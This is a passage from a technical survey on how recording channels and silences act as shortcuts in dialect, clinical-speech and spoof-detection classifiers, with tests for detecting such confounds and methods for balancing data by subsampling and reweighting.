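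Verdet, Matrouf and colleagues (2010), in *Channel Detectors for System Fusion in the Context of NIST LRE 2009*, trained a classifier to tell telephone-band clips of Voice of America from ordinary calls. It was right for 88% of 30-second clips, even though both types had passed through a telephone line. For eight languages with both types of training data, a language-recognition system trained on the broadcast clips had an average detection cost (a weighted error rate) of 1.3% on broadcast clips and 9.9% on ordinary calls.

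In the full evaluation of 23 languages, Verdet and colleagues had training data from broadcasts for 22 but from ordinary calls for only 11. Many languages therefore had only one type of recording. The broadcast system's cost on ordinary calls was 25.4%, but this figure combines the effects of the missing data and the larger number of languages.

### Different sources for training and testing in MGB-3

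The dialect task of the 2017 Multi-Genre Broadcast challenge (MGB-3) tested whether systems could handle a change in audio source. Participants had to label Al Jazeera news broadcasts as Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf, North African or Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and writing. The organisers provided 53.6 hours of recorded broadcasts for training, but downloaded the 10 hours of development audio and 10.1 hours of test audio directly from a high-quality video server.

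Shon, Ali and Glass (2017) describe the winning system in *MIT-QCRI Arabic Dialect Identification System for the 2017 Multi-Genre Broadcast Challenge*. The organisers' baseline represented each clip by an i-vector, an older type of embedding that summarises how the clip's sound differs from average speech. It labelled 55% of the test clips correctly when it learned from the training set alone, and 66% when it also learned from the development set, which had ten hours of speech from the same source as the test clips.

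Shon and colleagues went further by giving the two sources different weights. They computed an average i-vector for each dialect in each set and combined the two averages:

dialect model = (1 − γ) × training average + γ × development average

A value of γ = 0.83 worked best on the test set. This gave the development set's averages 83% of the weight, even though that set was less than a fifth of the size of the training set.

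The team's other approach used transcripts. One program transcribed each clip as Arabic text, and another transcribed it as a sequence of speech sounds. Classifiers then used the frequencies of short sequences of letters or sounds. Shon and colleagues point out that a transcript contains words and not the sound of the recording, so a change of source should affect it less. When they combined these classifiers with the i-vector system, accuracy on the test set rose from 61% to 68% for the version trained only on the training set, and from 70% to 75% for their best version.

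These gains fit their explanation but do not prove it. Transcripts also contain vocabulary, which helps recognise dialects in any recording conditions, and combining classifiers that make different mistakes often helps. Separating the two effects would require comparing the gains on matched and mismatched recordings. The best version's results cannot be used for this comparison because its matched set, the development set, was also part of its training data.

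As with the phone recognisers for Arabic calls, transcription errors can still carry information about the channel, as Shon and colleagues acknowledge. In *A Study of the Influence of Speech Type on Automatic Language Recognition*, Abejón, Toledano and colleagues show how serious this problem can be for a system that distinguishes five languages using only sequences of speech sounds. Its average EER on telephone conversations was 6% when it was trained on telephone conversations and 19% when it was trained on broadcast news. The two training sets also differed in speaking style and amount of data, so the channel may be responsible for only part of the increase.

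The documented problem in MGB-3 is channel mismatch. There would also be a shortcut if recording conditions within the training set differed by dialect. This is plausible, since studio newsreaders mostly use Standard Arabic while dialect speakers are more likely to be guests or callers, but Shon and colleagues do not report recording conditions by dialect.

### Recording quality across Arabic collections

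Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues (2026) measured such differences between collections for Arab Voices, a project that brings 31 Arabic speech datasets into a common format. They used a neural network to estimate the quality of each recording without a clean version for comparison. One of its outputs, SI-SDR, is the estimated strength of the speech relative to noise and distortion, in decibels. These are the averages for some of the collections, with standard deviations in the last column:

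| Collection | Main variety | Source | Estimated SI-SDR | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASR | Standard Arabic | Al Jazeera | 22.4 dB | 5.3 dB |
| MGB-3 (speech recognition task) | Egyptian | YouTube | 16.7 dB | 7.7 dB |
| MGB-5 | Moroccan | YouTube | 11.8 dB | 10.8 dB |
| Appen Iraqi | Iraqi | Telephone | 9.9 dB | 9.4 dB |
| SADA | Saudi | Broadcast | 9.5 dB | 10.1 dB |
| Appen Gulf | Gulf | Telephone | 8.5 dB | 9.4 dB |
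| CALLHOME | Egyptian | Telephone | 4.2 dB | 9.3 dB |

Egyptian appears near the top and at the bottom, so the collection affects recording quality more than the dialect does. Anyone who took Standard Arabic from QASR and Egyptian from CALLHOME would strongly link quality to label. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a single threshold at about 16 decibels would put 89% of the clips in the right collection. The scores of Moroccan and Egyptian YouTube clips overlap much more, and the same calculation gives about 60%.

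But similar scores do not show that two collections have the same channel. The Appen Gulf and Iraqi calls differ by only 1.4 decibels, yet Bořil and colleagues' classifier could tell them apart about three times out of four using only silence.

Quality scores can also differ for reasons other than the channel. Sullivan and colleagues had a native speaker rate a sample, and the estimates did not consistently match the listener's ratings. Some Quran recitations and some emotional speech received very low estimates of perceptual quality, although the listener rated them 4 out of 5. The style of speaking may have lowered the network's estimates.

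Recent training sets still combine sources in this way. For ADI-20, Elleuch and colleagues started from a YouTube collection of 17 country dialects. They added Standard Arabic from an earlier dataset and from news broadcasts, and took most of their Tunisian speech from a separate corpus. The evaluation sets largely follow the same division, so recognising the source could help a model in both training and testing.

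ARCADE uses radio stations to label Arabic speech by city. Nacar and colleagues recorded 3,790 clips of 30 seconds from radio streams in 58 cities across 19 countries. One to three of eleven native Arabic speakers annotated each clip, marking whether the speech was standard, dialectal or mixed, how sure they were, and whether to keep the clip. They rejected about a third of the material, mostly music, overlapping voices and Quran recitation. They excluded recitation because stations often play famous reciters from other countries. These checks remove some clips whose speakers are unlikely to be local, but the annotators did not have to identify the city from the speech, so the city label still comes from the station.

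Sound quality varied by city, with average signal-to-noise ratios above 25 decibels in Moroccan cities and parts of Algeria and far lower ones in some cities in Sudan and the Levant. Nacar and colleagues warn that a model could mistake poor audio for a feature of a dialect. Some of the variation may come from what the stations aired, since rejected clips, many of which contained music, had a lower average ratio than the others.

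ARCADE and Arab Voices show that recording quality is associated with place or dialect, which is the first condition for a shortcut. Neither project trained a dialect classifier, so they don't show whether a model would use that association.

### Haitian Creole and West African French

The closest thing to evidence of reliance comes from NIST's 2015 language recognition evaluation, which asked systems to distinguish related varieties, such as Haitian Creole and West African French. Zhao, Banse and colleagues (2016) report that results for this pair were close to random, while Polish and Russian were the easiest group.

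In *The MITLL NIST LRE 2015 Language Recognition System*, Torres-Carrasquillo, Dehak and colleagues investigated why their system had failed on the French pair after doing well on it during development. When they plotted the recordings in two dimensions, telephone conversations formed one cluster and calls from broadcasts formed another, with little separation between the languages within either cluster. Polish and Russian recordings also separated by source, but the two languages remained distinct within each source. The team concluded that the training data for the French pair had covered few combinations of language and source, while the evaluation required the system to work across sources.

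The sizes of the training files suggest what the combinations were. West African French came in 34 files averaging nearly seven minutes of speech, similar to the files for the Arabic dialects, which the evaluation took from telephone conversations. Haitian Creole came in 323 files averaging 28 seconds, similar to those for Standard Arabic, which it took from broadcasts. For the evaluation itself, Jones and colleagues list 484 Haitian segments, all from telephone conversations, and 369 West African segments, 332 of them from telephone conversations.

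If the system had learned to label broadcast calls as Haitian and telephone conversations as West African, it would have mislabelled every Haitian segment and correctly labelled 90% of the West African ones. Its UAR would have been 45%, which is also close to chance.

The corpus designers had tried to prevent this. They wanted at least two broadcast sources per language, and they asked callers in every language to phone people both inside and outside the United States, so that no telephone network would carry only one language. These rules did not ensure that each variety had both broadcasts and conversations: all 421 British English segments in the evaluation came from broadcasts, compared with 55 of the 368 American ones. Answering "British" for every broadcast and "American" for every conversation would give a UAR of 92.5%. Verdet and colleagues' source detector was right 88% of the time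 overall. A detector with that accuracy on both broadcasts and conversations would still give a UAR of about 82%.

The system failed on the French pair when the sources changed, as one would expect from a shortcut. Ordinary mismatch could also explain the failure, especially with only two and a half hours of Haitian training data. McLaren, Castan and Ferrer (2016), in *Analyzing the effect of channel mismatch on the SRI language recognition evaluation*, also attribute most of the difference between their development and evaluation results to an unexpected change in acoustic conditions, but such a change can hurt a system with or without a shortcut. Recall for each language would help to distinguish the two explanations. Recall near 0% for Haitian Creole and 90% for West African French would point to the source rule, while recall near 50% for both would suggest that the system had no useful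 cue left.

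## Testing datasets and models for channel shortcuts

The failure on Haitian Creole and West African French came to light only when the evaluation changed the sources. A team can look for the same problem in advance with four tests, listed here from the cheapest to the most informative:

1. Tabulate the source, device, bandwidth and estimated noise of the recordings for each dialect. Large differences mean that a channel cue is present in the collection.
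2. Train a classifier on those measurements alone. A high score means that they are sufficient to predict the dialect.
3. Train a classifier on the parts of the recordings in which nobody speaks. A high score again points to a sufficient cue, possibly one that nobody thought to measure.
4. Change the channel of a fixed set of test clips and count how many predictions change. This can show that the accent model uses the cue.

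The first three tests examine the dataset and don't need an accent model. Much of the experience with all four tests comes from medical speech analysis and synthetic speech detection.

### Recording conditions by dialect

Suppose that a team recorded 80% of its northerners in a studio and the rest by telephone, but 90% of its southerners by telephone. The rule "telephone means south" then labels 80% of the northerners and 90% of the southerners correctly, for a UAR of 85%. For C dialects d and any list of recording types r, the best rule of this kind reaches

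UAR = (1/C) Σ_r max_d P(r | d)

where P(r | d) is the share of dialect d's recordings that are of type r. The formula exaggerates when types are rare. If every speaker used their own phone, each phone would occur with only one dialect and the result would be 100%, although no phone would help to label a new speaker. It is safer to derive the rule from some speakers and score it on others.

Testers need to identify the recording device from the dataset's documentation and the bandwidth from the spectrum, because the file format isn't a reliable guide to either. The three Dutch collections of cancer patients' speech in *XPPG-PCA* were made with different recorders and microphones, but all ended up as files with 16,000 samples per second.

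For measurements on a continuous scale, such as noise level, Rubio and colleagues compare whole distributions. If a measurement has distribution P in one class and Q in the other, and M is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The score is 0 when the two classes have identical distributions of a measurement and 1 when the distributions do not overlap. Rubio and colleagues computed it for eleven measurements of human and synthetic speech. In ASVspoof 2019, a standard benchmark for detecting synthetic speech, measurements of silence strongly separated the two classes in both the training and test data. The difference nearly vanished in the ASVspoof 5 test data, where the benchmark's makers had trimmed the silence. It remained in the ASVspoof 5 training data, so adding them to the 2019 data strengthened the association between silence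 and class. Pooling accent collections could have the same effect if each new collection pairs the same dialects with the same kinds of equipment.

### Predicting the label from measurements alone

Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, call a classifier of this kind a nuisance classifier and hope that it fails. From a single measurement w, such as the signal-to-noise ratio or the proportion of non-speech, it computes

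ℓ = log [p(w | class A) / p(w | class B)]

using distributions estimated from the training data. In an ideal dataset, ℓ would be zero for every test recording.

Most of the synthetic clips in ASVspoof 2019 have much less silence at the beginning and end than the human ones. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) gave a small network only the length of each clip's leading silence, and it reached an EER of 15.1% on the test set. The EER was 31.1% on the development set, where fewer of the synthesis methods produced tell-tale short silences. A measurement-only baseline should therefore use the same test set as the model it checks.

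Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained a similar classifier on the leading and trailing silence. Its EER on the ASVspoof test set was 18.8% or 23.4%, depending on how quiet a sound had to be to count as silence. On In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake clips of public figures, it was 49% to 58%, no better than guessing. The median leading silence in the ASVspoof test set was longer for human speech (0.77 seconds) than for synthetic speech (0.05 seconds), but on In-the-Wild it was shorter for human speech (0 seconds, versus 0.24 for synthetic).

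Sahidullah and colleagues also propose a way to link such a measurement to a trained model. They fit a regression to the model's scores s, in simplified form

s = μ + d·y + β·ℓ + ε

where y is 1 for class A and 0 for class B. A clearly positive β means that, among recordings with the same label, the model gives higher scores to those whose measurements resemble class A. This comes closer to showing that the model uses the cue, but it is still a correlation. If speakers with stronger accents happened to live in noisier houses, β could be positive even for a model that ignored the noise.

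Estimates of recording quality can also depend on the speaker's voice. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, studied two collections of recordings that researchers use to detect dysarthria, a disorder of the muscle control needed for speech. The estimated signal-to-noise ratio in UA-Speech averaged 3.7 decibels for healthy speakers and −7.6 for dysarthric ones. In TORGO the averages were 2.1 and −4.0. Other estimators gave very different absolute values but also showed a difference between the groups. This difference doesn't prove that the rooms or microphones differed, since disordered speech can itself lower such estimates. Measuring the noise level only in the pauses avoids most of this problem.

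The spread within each group was 11 to 16 decibels. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the averages would label only about 66% of the UA-Speech recordings and 59% of the TORGO recordings correctly. But a modest score from a few measurements is only weak evidence that a dataset has no channel shortcuts, as the Gulf and Iraqi telephone calls showed.

### Classifying recordings from their pauses

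Researchers can use a non-speech baseline, like the one on Arabic telephone calls, without guessing which measurement matters. A striking result outside dialect work comes from the Pitt corpus, in which people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy older people describe the same picture. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained the speech network wav2vec 2.0 on different parts of these recordings, using one recording per person. The network labelled 97.2% of people correctly from the full recordings, 90.3% from the participants' speech and 98.9% from silence.

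Silence was much less informative in the other collections. Accuracy on silence was 57.3% in a Mandarin collection with the same task, and 56.7% and 61.3% in two challenge datasets that the organisers had made from Pitt recordings by removing noise and evening out the volume. When Liu and colleagues processed the Pitt recordings in a similar way, accuracy on silence fell from 98.9% to 63.1%. A model that always answered "Alzheimer's disease" would have been about as accurate, because 168 of the 267 people they had selected (63%) had the disease. Accuracy on the full recordings fell to 82.0%, about the same as in the other collections.

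The team also trained a model on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewer's voice from each recording, with the participant's diagnosis as the correct answer. It was right 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% in the Mandarin collection. Because this model had learned from speech rather than silence, the result suggests that it used something present in both speakers' audio, such as background noise. The interviewers may also have spoken differently to patients, for instance by prompting them more. The same experiment would suit an accent collection in which one fieldworker interviewed speakers of several dialects, although fieldworkers may drift towards the accent of the person they are talking to.

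Schu and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier on either the speech or the non-speech in their two dysarthria collections. They tested on one speaker at a time and took a majority vote over that speaker's recordings. In UA-Speech, which has 15 patients and 13 healthy speakers, all seven were more accurate on non-speech than on speech. One based on cepstral coefficients was 81% accurate on speech and 100% accurate on non-speech. In TORGO, five of the seven were at least 20 percentage points more accurate on non-speech. UA-Speech has more than twice as much non-speech as speech per speaker, so the extra audio may have helped the non-speech classifiers.

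The classifier that used wav2vec 2.0 without further training was an exception, labelling only 58% of UA-Speech speakers correctly from non-speech. Schu and colleagues expected this, because the network had learned from a large amount of noisy speech and should be less affected by noise. However, it was only 55% accurate on speech, and labelling every speaker dysarthric would have scored 54%, so it seems to have learned very little from either. A low score on non-speech is reassuring only if the same kind of classifier does well on speech.

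### Five clinical collections

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, extended the comparison to five collections. The task was to detect depression in DAIC-WOZ, dysarthria in TORGO, and Parkinson's disease in NeuroVoz and MDVR-KCL. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so its task was to identify the recording site. Jouaiti and Ma trained classifiers on the first second of each recording, on its silent parts, and on the whole recording, with and without noise suppression. No speaker appeared in both the training and test sets.

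They report weighted F1 scores, which average the F-score over the classes in proportion to their size. With wav2vec 2.0 embeddings, the scores were:

| Collection | Speakers | First second | Silence | Full audio | First second, denoised | Silence, denoised | Full audio, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 15 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
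| UCLASS (site) | 128 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| MDVR-KCL | 37 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | 112 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

In TORGO and DAIC-WOZ, about 85% of recordings have no detectable speech in the first second, so scoring a model on that second largely repeats the test on non-speech. In NeuroVoz the figure is only 10%, so a good score on the first second does not suggest a shortcut.

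Jouaiti and Ma conclude that silence often matched or beat full audio. They also tested two sets of hand-designed acoustic features, for a total of 15 combinations of features and collection. Silence did at least as well as full audio in 8 of them before noise suppression and in 3 afterwards. None of the 8 involved Parkinson's disease. In MDVR-KCL, the wav2vec score was 0.46 on silence, about chance, and 0.74 on full audio. The simplest explanation is that most of the useful information in that collection was in the speech.

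Some of the other results are less alarming than they look. In DAIC-WOZ, 209 of the 275 participants were not depressed, and a model that labelled everyone as not depressed would have a weighted F1 of about 0.66. The three identical scores of 0.74 may therefore mean that the classifier learned little from any part of the recording. With one of the hand-designed feature sets, the scores were 0.66, 0.67 and 0.66, which is no better than labelling everyone as not depressed.

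TORGO's scores are high, but Jouaiti and Ma tested on only about 20% of the speakers, or three people. MDVR-KCL had about seven test speakers, and one of its results is hard to explain except by chance. With the larger feature set, the score on silence rose from 0.52 to 0.87 after noise suppression, above the 0.73 for the full denoised recordings. One way to judge such small tests is to shuffle the labels among the speakers many times, retrain each time, and see how often chance alone produces a score as high as the real one.

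The results do support two practical warnings. First, a dataset still needs the other tests even if its metadata lists the same device for every recording. NeuroVoz's documentation states that everyone was recorded with the same equipment in the same environment, yet the two hand-designed feature sets scored 0.68 and 0.71 on silence, almost the same as on full audio. Second, removing the most obvious cue can leave others that are enough to classify the recordings. The most influential features in TORGO concerned loudness, so Jouaiti and Ma gave all the recordings the same average level, but the score on silence was still 0.92.

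### When the pauses contain real information

A high score on "silence" is a false alarm if the silence contains speech. Jouaiti and Ma's detector counted sound as speech only if it was very likely to be speech, and added a margin of 30 milliseconds on each side. The team that studied the Arabic calls had used 400 milliseconds. With a short margin, the silence can include a weak *h*, the end of an *s* or, in a reverberant room, the fading echo of a vowel. Hesitations are a further risk in accent recognition. French speakers tend to hesitate with a different vowel from English speakers, so a detector that discards "um" and "euh" as non-speech leaves a real linguistic cue in the silence.

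Repeating the experiment with wider margins is an easy check. If accuracy falls steadily as the margin grows from 30 to 400 milliseconds, leaked speech was probably responsible. If it stays the same, the background is the more likely source. It also helps to listen to a sample. When Jouaiti and Ma checked MDVR-KCL by hand, they found that the first second sometimes contained an experimenter speaking faintly. If different experimenters recorded the patients and the healthy speakers, a model could infer the diagnosis from the experimenters' voices, a shortcut that replacing the microphone would not remove.

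Genuine pauses can be informative too. Dysarthria affects breathing, so an audible breath between words may be a symptom. Patients may also pause for longer, and a classifier could learn this if the joined-up silence from each recording kept its full length. Cutting every sample of silence to the same length prevents that. Müller and colleagues similarly accept that synthetic speech may fail to reproduce the faint background noise of a real recording, and that a detector may legitimately use this difference. They object only to the uneven length of the silences.

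Breaths and pause lengths are less clearly part of an accent. A model that used them to tell northerners from southerners might be detecting a difference in speaking style, for instance if one group read aloud and the other chatted.

### Trimming silence from fake-voice recordings

Testing whether a model uses the silence when it also receives speech requires altering the recordings. Müller and colleagues trained a network on the full ASVspoof recordings, then trimmed the silence from the beginning and end of the test clips. The network's EER rose from 7.4% to 35.3%.

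Such an increase has at least three possible explanations. The network may have relied on the length of the silence, it may have lost legitimate information from the background, or it may have done badly because it had never encountered trimmed clips. Elabid and Arar therefore tested all four combinations of trimmed and untrimmed training and test data. They used WavLM, another pretrained speech network, and trained only a small classifier on the output of one of its 12 layers at a time. The EERs for the fourth layer, with the average and standard deviation over time as input, were:

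| Training clips | Untrimmed test clips | Trimmed test clips |
|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| Trimmed | 5.37% | 5.99% |

Trimming the test clips raised the first classifier's error by 6.27 points and the second's by only 0.62. The difference, 5.65 points, measures how much more the first depended on the silence. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain much of this difference, since the classifier trained on trimmed clips was, if anything, slightly better on untrimmed clips, which it had never encountered. The pattern held at every layer, with increases of 6.3 to 19.9 points for the first classifier. On In-the-Wild, where long silences did not indicate human speech, trimming the test clips hardly affected classifiers trained on untrimmed ones.

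The shortcut also affected which layers seemed useful. With the same kind of input, the first layer's EER was 3.15% on untrimmed clips and 15.97% when both training and test clips were trimmed. Anyone who chooses a layer for accent recognition by its score on a confounded collection could overrate it for the same reason.

Trimming also has side effects. Elabid and Arar counted sound as silence if it was 40 decibels below the loudest moment, and they warn that stricter thresholds of 20 or 15 decibels may also remove quiet speech. In accent recordings, this could include the *h* at the start of a sentence. Adding zeros to the end of a trimmed clip to restore its length changes WavLM's features for the remaining speech, because the model rescales part of its input using statistics of the whole clip. At the fourth layer, padding changed the features of trimmed clips by 44% of their usual size.

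Cutting out every pause is riskier still. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) found that detectors had difficulty with speech with all silence removed, even after retraining on such speech. It suggests that joining the remaining pieces destroys the normal connection between speech and silence. A drop in accuracy after removing every pause is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

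### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, created the association between channel and label themselves. They processed either all the human or all the synthetic clips in the training data, for example by MP3 compression. In matched tests they processed the same class again, and in swapped tests the other one. The detector was a Gaussian mixture model, which had an EER of 7.9% on the original data. Sahidullah and colleagues later repeated the swapped tests with AASIST, a neural network that they trained with random noise and filtering:

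| Processing | Mixture model, matched | Mixture model, swapped | AASIST, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0% | 98–100% | 36% |
| White noise | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mu-law coding | 0.4% | 79–82% | 2% |
| Non-speech set to zero | 1–2% | 82–91% | 2–27% |
| Loudness | 8% | 8–9% | 8–10% |

An EER near 100% means that the detector ranks almost every human clip below almost every synthetic one. It reliably recognises something other than what the label is supposed to mean. A mismatch between training and test conditions did not have this effect by itself. When Sahidullah and colleagues trained the mixture model on clean clips and added noise to both classes in the test, its EER was 53%, about what guessing would give.

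The row for mu-law, the telephone codec, shows that a model may not use a cue even when that cue is enough to separate the classes. The mixture model separated the classes almost perfectly from the coding, but AASIST's EER was about 2% whichever class had the coding. The random distortions during training may have made the codec's traces unreliable, or AASIST may have found an easier cue in the speech. An audit therefore has to test the model that a team plans to use.

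Sahidullah and colleagues also found a shortcut already present in the original data. They trained the mixture model on that data and replaced the non-speech in some test clips with zeros. The EER was 2% when they altered only the synthetic clips and 87% when they altered only the human clips. The model had evidently learned to treat missing background sound as a sign of synthesis.

### Changing the channel of accented clips

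For an accent model, the experiment should start with clean, full-bandwidth clips of every dialect. The team passes each clip through simulations of the channels in the training data, using the same filters, codecs and background noise, and compares the model's answers before and after. The team should also run each clip through the same software without the channel, in case the processing itself alters the audio.

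Accuracy can hide the result. Suppose that a model labels 80 of 100 northern clips and 80 of 100 southern ones correctly, and the team then passes all 200 through the telephone line that came with southerners in training. Two possible outcomes are:

| | Northern clips correct | Southern clips correct | Clips labelled "south" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| The line only hides the vowels | 65 | 65 | 100 |
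| The line counts as evidence for "south" | 40 | 95 | 155 |

Overall accuracy is about the same in the last two rows, at 65% and 67.5%. The number of clips labelled "south" tells them apart. If b clips change from "north" to "south" and c change the other way, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

will usually lie between −2 and 2 when the channel favours neither label. With 65 changes to "south" and 10 to "north", z is 6.4.

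This formula assumes that the clips are independent, which they are not if each speaker contributes several. The safer method is to draw random samples of speakers, keeping all of each speaker's clips together, and measure how much the result varies. Elabid and Arar compared six pairs of classifiers on In-the-Wild and found that trimming lowered the error significantly in all six when they resampled individual files, but in only three when they resampled speakers.

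Even a result that favours one label needs a control, because a landline can make a British vowel resemble an American one, and a model that uses only vowels could then favour one label too. Rubio and colleagues consider filters ambiguous for a similar reason. When they removed everything below 2,000 hertz from all the test clips, the error cost of each of their five detectors rose to at least 4.8 times its original value, and they concluded that the filter had removed genuine cues.

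A useful control is a second telephone line with the same bandwidth that was not associated with either dialect in training. If the same clips get many more "south" labels through the southern line than through the control line, the vowels are probably not the reason. Another test replaces only the pauses in northern clips with pauses from southern recordings. Joining pieces of audio can leave clicks, so pauses from other northerners serve as the control. If the southern pauses change many more labels than the control pauses, the model is using the background. If they change none, the model may still be using how the line changes the sound of the vowels.

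### Finding cues that nobody suspected

All these tests depend on someone knowing what to change. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, propose a way to search for unknown cues in four steps:

1. Divide a clip into 100-millisecond segments, silence different combinations of them, and record how the classifier's output changes. A second model learns from these trials how important each segment is.
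2. Keep roughly the most important tenth of the clip and silence the rest.
3. Have six audio-language models, which can describe sounds in words, caption what is left.
4. Have a text model summarise the captions of 30 clips per class as five concepts that recur in that class and not in the others. A concept counts only if at least three of the six captioning models lead to it.

Bolaños and colleagues tested the method on their five classifiers trained with paired sounds, such as applause with laughter. For four of the pairs, recall fell significantly on clips without the second sound. The largest drop, from 0.85 to 0.58, was for liquids paired with female speech.

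The method clearly identified three of these four shortcuts, with the concepts "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking". For birds paired with wind, it produced only "continuous sound", but from that a person would at least know what to listen for. The fifth classifier, for dogs paired with ticking clocks, had not learned the shortcut, and the method found barking, whimpering and similar sounds but no clocks. This is encouraging, because a method that only listed the sounds in the training clips would probably have included clocks. But it is a single negative case, and the captions contained mistakes, such as "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for a small dog.

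In accent data, a search like this could find a beep at the start of every southern call, or an interviewer's voice. It is less suited to detecting a microphone or codec, which affects every segment of the recording, so no tenth of a second stands out as more important than the others. The segments that remain would also be captioned as ordinary speech.

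## Balancing recording conditions across dialects

When such tests show that recording conditions predict the dialect, the most direct remedy is to change the data to remove that link. This is easiest before collection starts, while the team can still choose which microphone each speaker uses. After collection, the team can only discard clips, give some clips more weight, or change the training objective.

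### Recording every dialect the same way

One approach is to use identical equipment everywhere. *The Big Australian Speech Corpus (The Big ASC)* (Wagner, Tran and colleagues, 2010) describes a portable box of microphones, cameras and recording hardware designed for a survey of Australian English. The box folds out into a table, so every site has the same devices and spacing. According to *AusTalk*, Alveo's page on the finished collection, the project recorded almost a thousand adults in 15 places between 2011 and 2013. The uniformly recorded Pan-Arabic corpus suggests that this approach can work, since its silences did not reveal the dialect.

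Recording every dialect with the same microphone leaves two problems. The rooms can still differ from place to place, and a model trained on one microphone may do badly on others. Recording every dialect on the same mix of devices avoids the second problem. If 30% of northerners and 30% of southerners call by telephone, the model can't use telephone sound to tell the dialects apart, but it still learns how both sound over the telephone.

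A stricter approach is to record each speaker on several devices at once. For *3D-Speaker*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2023) recorded over 10,000 people in China this way, using phones, tablets, laptops and other devices placed between 10 centimetres and 4 metres from the speaker. They shuffled the devices before each session. In 1,074 of the sessions, the speaker used standard Mandarin and then a regional dialect. Within these sessions, a model cannot use the device or the speaker's identity to tell Mandarin from regional speech, and it probably cannot use the room either. Comparisons between regional dialects are less well controlled, because speakers of the same dialect may have shared a recording site.

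Dialects are still hard to recognise with this design. Zheng and colleagues' baseline classifier labelled 96.8% of its training clips correctly, but only 29.4% of the clips from 240 new speakers, probably because it had memorised its training speakers. The collection has 518 speakers of Jin but only two of Xiang, and the team trained on a small subset to even out the dialects. Recording on more devices cannot make up for missing speakers, since all six recordings of a sentence capture the same pronunciation through different channels. All six also need to go into the same part of the split.

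### Why ordinary stratified sampling fails

Most teams work with recordings that already exist. Suppose that a collection contains these 200 clips:

| | Studio | Telephone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect A | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Dialect B | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The rule "studio means A, telephone means B" labels 170 of them correctly, or 85%.

Ordinary stratified sampling gives every part of a split the same proportions as the whole dataset, so the test set keeps the confound between dialect and recording channel. A test set with a fifth of the clips would have 18 studio and 2 telephone clips of dialect A, and 4 studio and 16 telephone clips of dialect B. A rule that labels every studio clip A and every telephone clip B gets 34 of these 40 right, or 85%, the same as on the full dataset.

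Equal numbers of clips per dialect don't help either, since both dialects already have 100. Balancing has to make each channel's share the same in both dialects:

P(channel | A) = P(channel | B)

Counting speakers as well as clips is safer. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting lung disease from speech, describes a collection in which one healthy person contributed a quarter of the recordings. Averaging over recordings instead of people reversed the apparent age difference between patients and healthy participants. Similarly, the ten telephone clips of dialect A might all come from one caller.

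### Discarding clips

Subsampling removes clips until both channels have the same dialect shares. There are only 20 studio clips of dialect B, so the team keeps 20 studio clips of dialect A. There are only 10 telephone clips of dialect A, so the team keeps 10 telephone clips of dialect B. This leaves 60 of the 200 clips, and the channel rule now labels 30 of them, or half, correctly.

The team can keep at most 60 clips if it also wants equal numbers of each dialect. Otherwise, it could keep all 100 clips of dialect A and 20 of dialect B (18 studio and 2 telephone). Both dialects would then be 90% studio, but the model would have only two clips to learn how dialect B sounds on the telephone.

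When conditions are balanced by discarding clips at random, the results depend partly on which clips remain. Repeating the random selection reduces this effect. *Detecting Distrust Towards the Skills of a Virtual Assistant Using Speech* (2020) describes an experiment in which some questions to the assistant occurred more often in one experimental condition than in the other, so a model could have recognised the question instead of the distrust. The experimenters balanced the two conditions within each question, trained on ten different random selections, and averaged the scores.

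### Weighting clips

Reweighting keeps all 200 clips but multiplies each one's training loss by a weight. A cell of the table, such as dialect A on the telephone, makes up a share P(dialect, channel) of the data. If dialect and channel were unrelated, its share would be P(dialect)P(channel). The weight that turns the actual share into the desired one is therefore

w = P(dialect) P(channel) / P(dialect, channel)

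*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) uses an equivalent form, P(label) / P(label | group). Here each dialect has a share of 0.5, the studio 0.55 and the telephone 0.45:

| | Clips | Actual share | Desired share | Weight | Weighted clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, studio | 90 | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.61 | 55 |
| A, telephone | 10 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 4.5 | 45 |
| B, studio | 20 | 0.10 | 0.275 | 2.75 | 55 |
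| B, telephone | 80 | 0.40 | 0.225 | 0.56 | 45 |

Both dialects now have 55 weighted studio clips and 45 weighted telephone clips, so the channel rule again scores 50%. A team can also sample clips with probabilities proportional to their weights and train as usual. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) attributes a similar pair of options, weighting and resampling, to Kamiran and Calders (2012).

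Unequal weights make the result depend heavily on a few clips. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted clips would give an average of the same precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 200² / 412.7 ≈ 97

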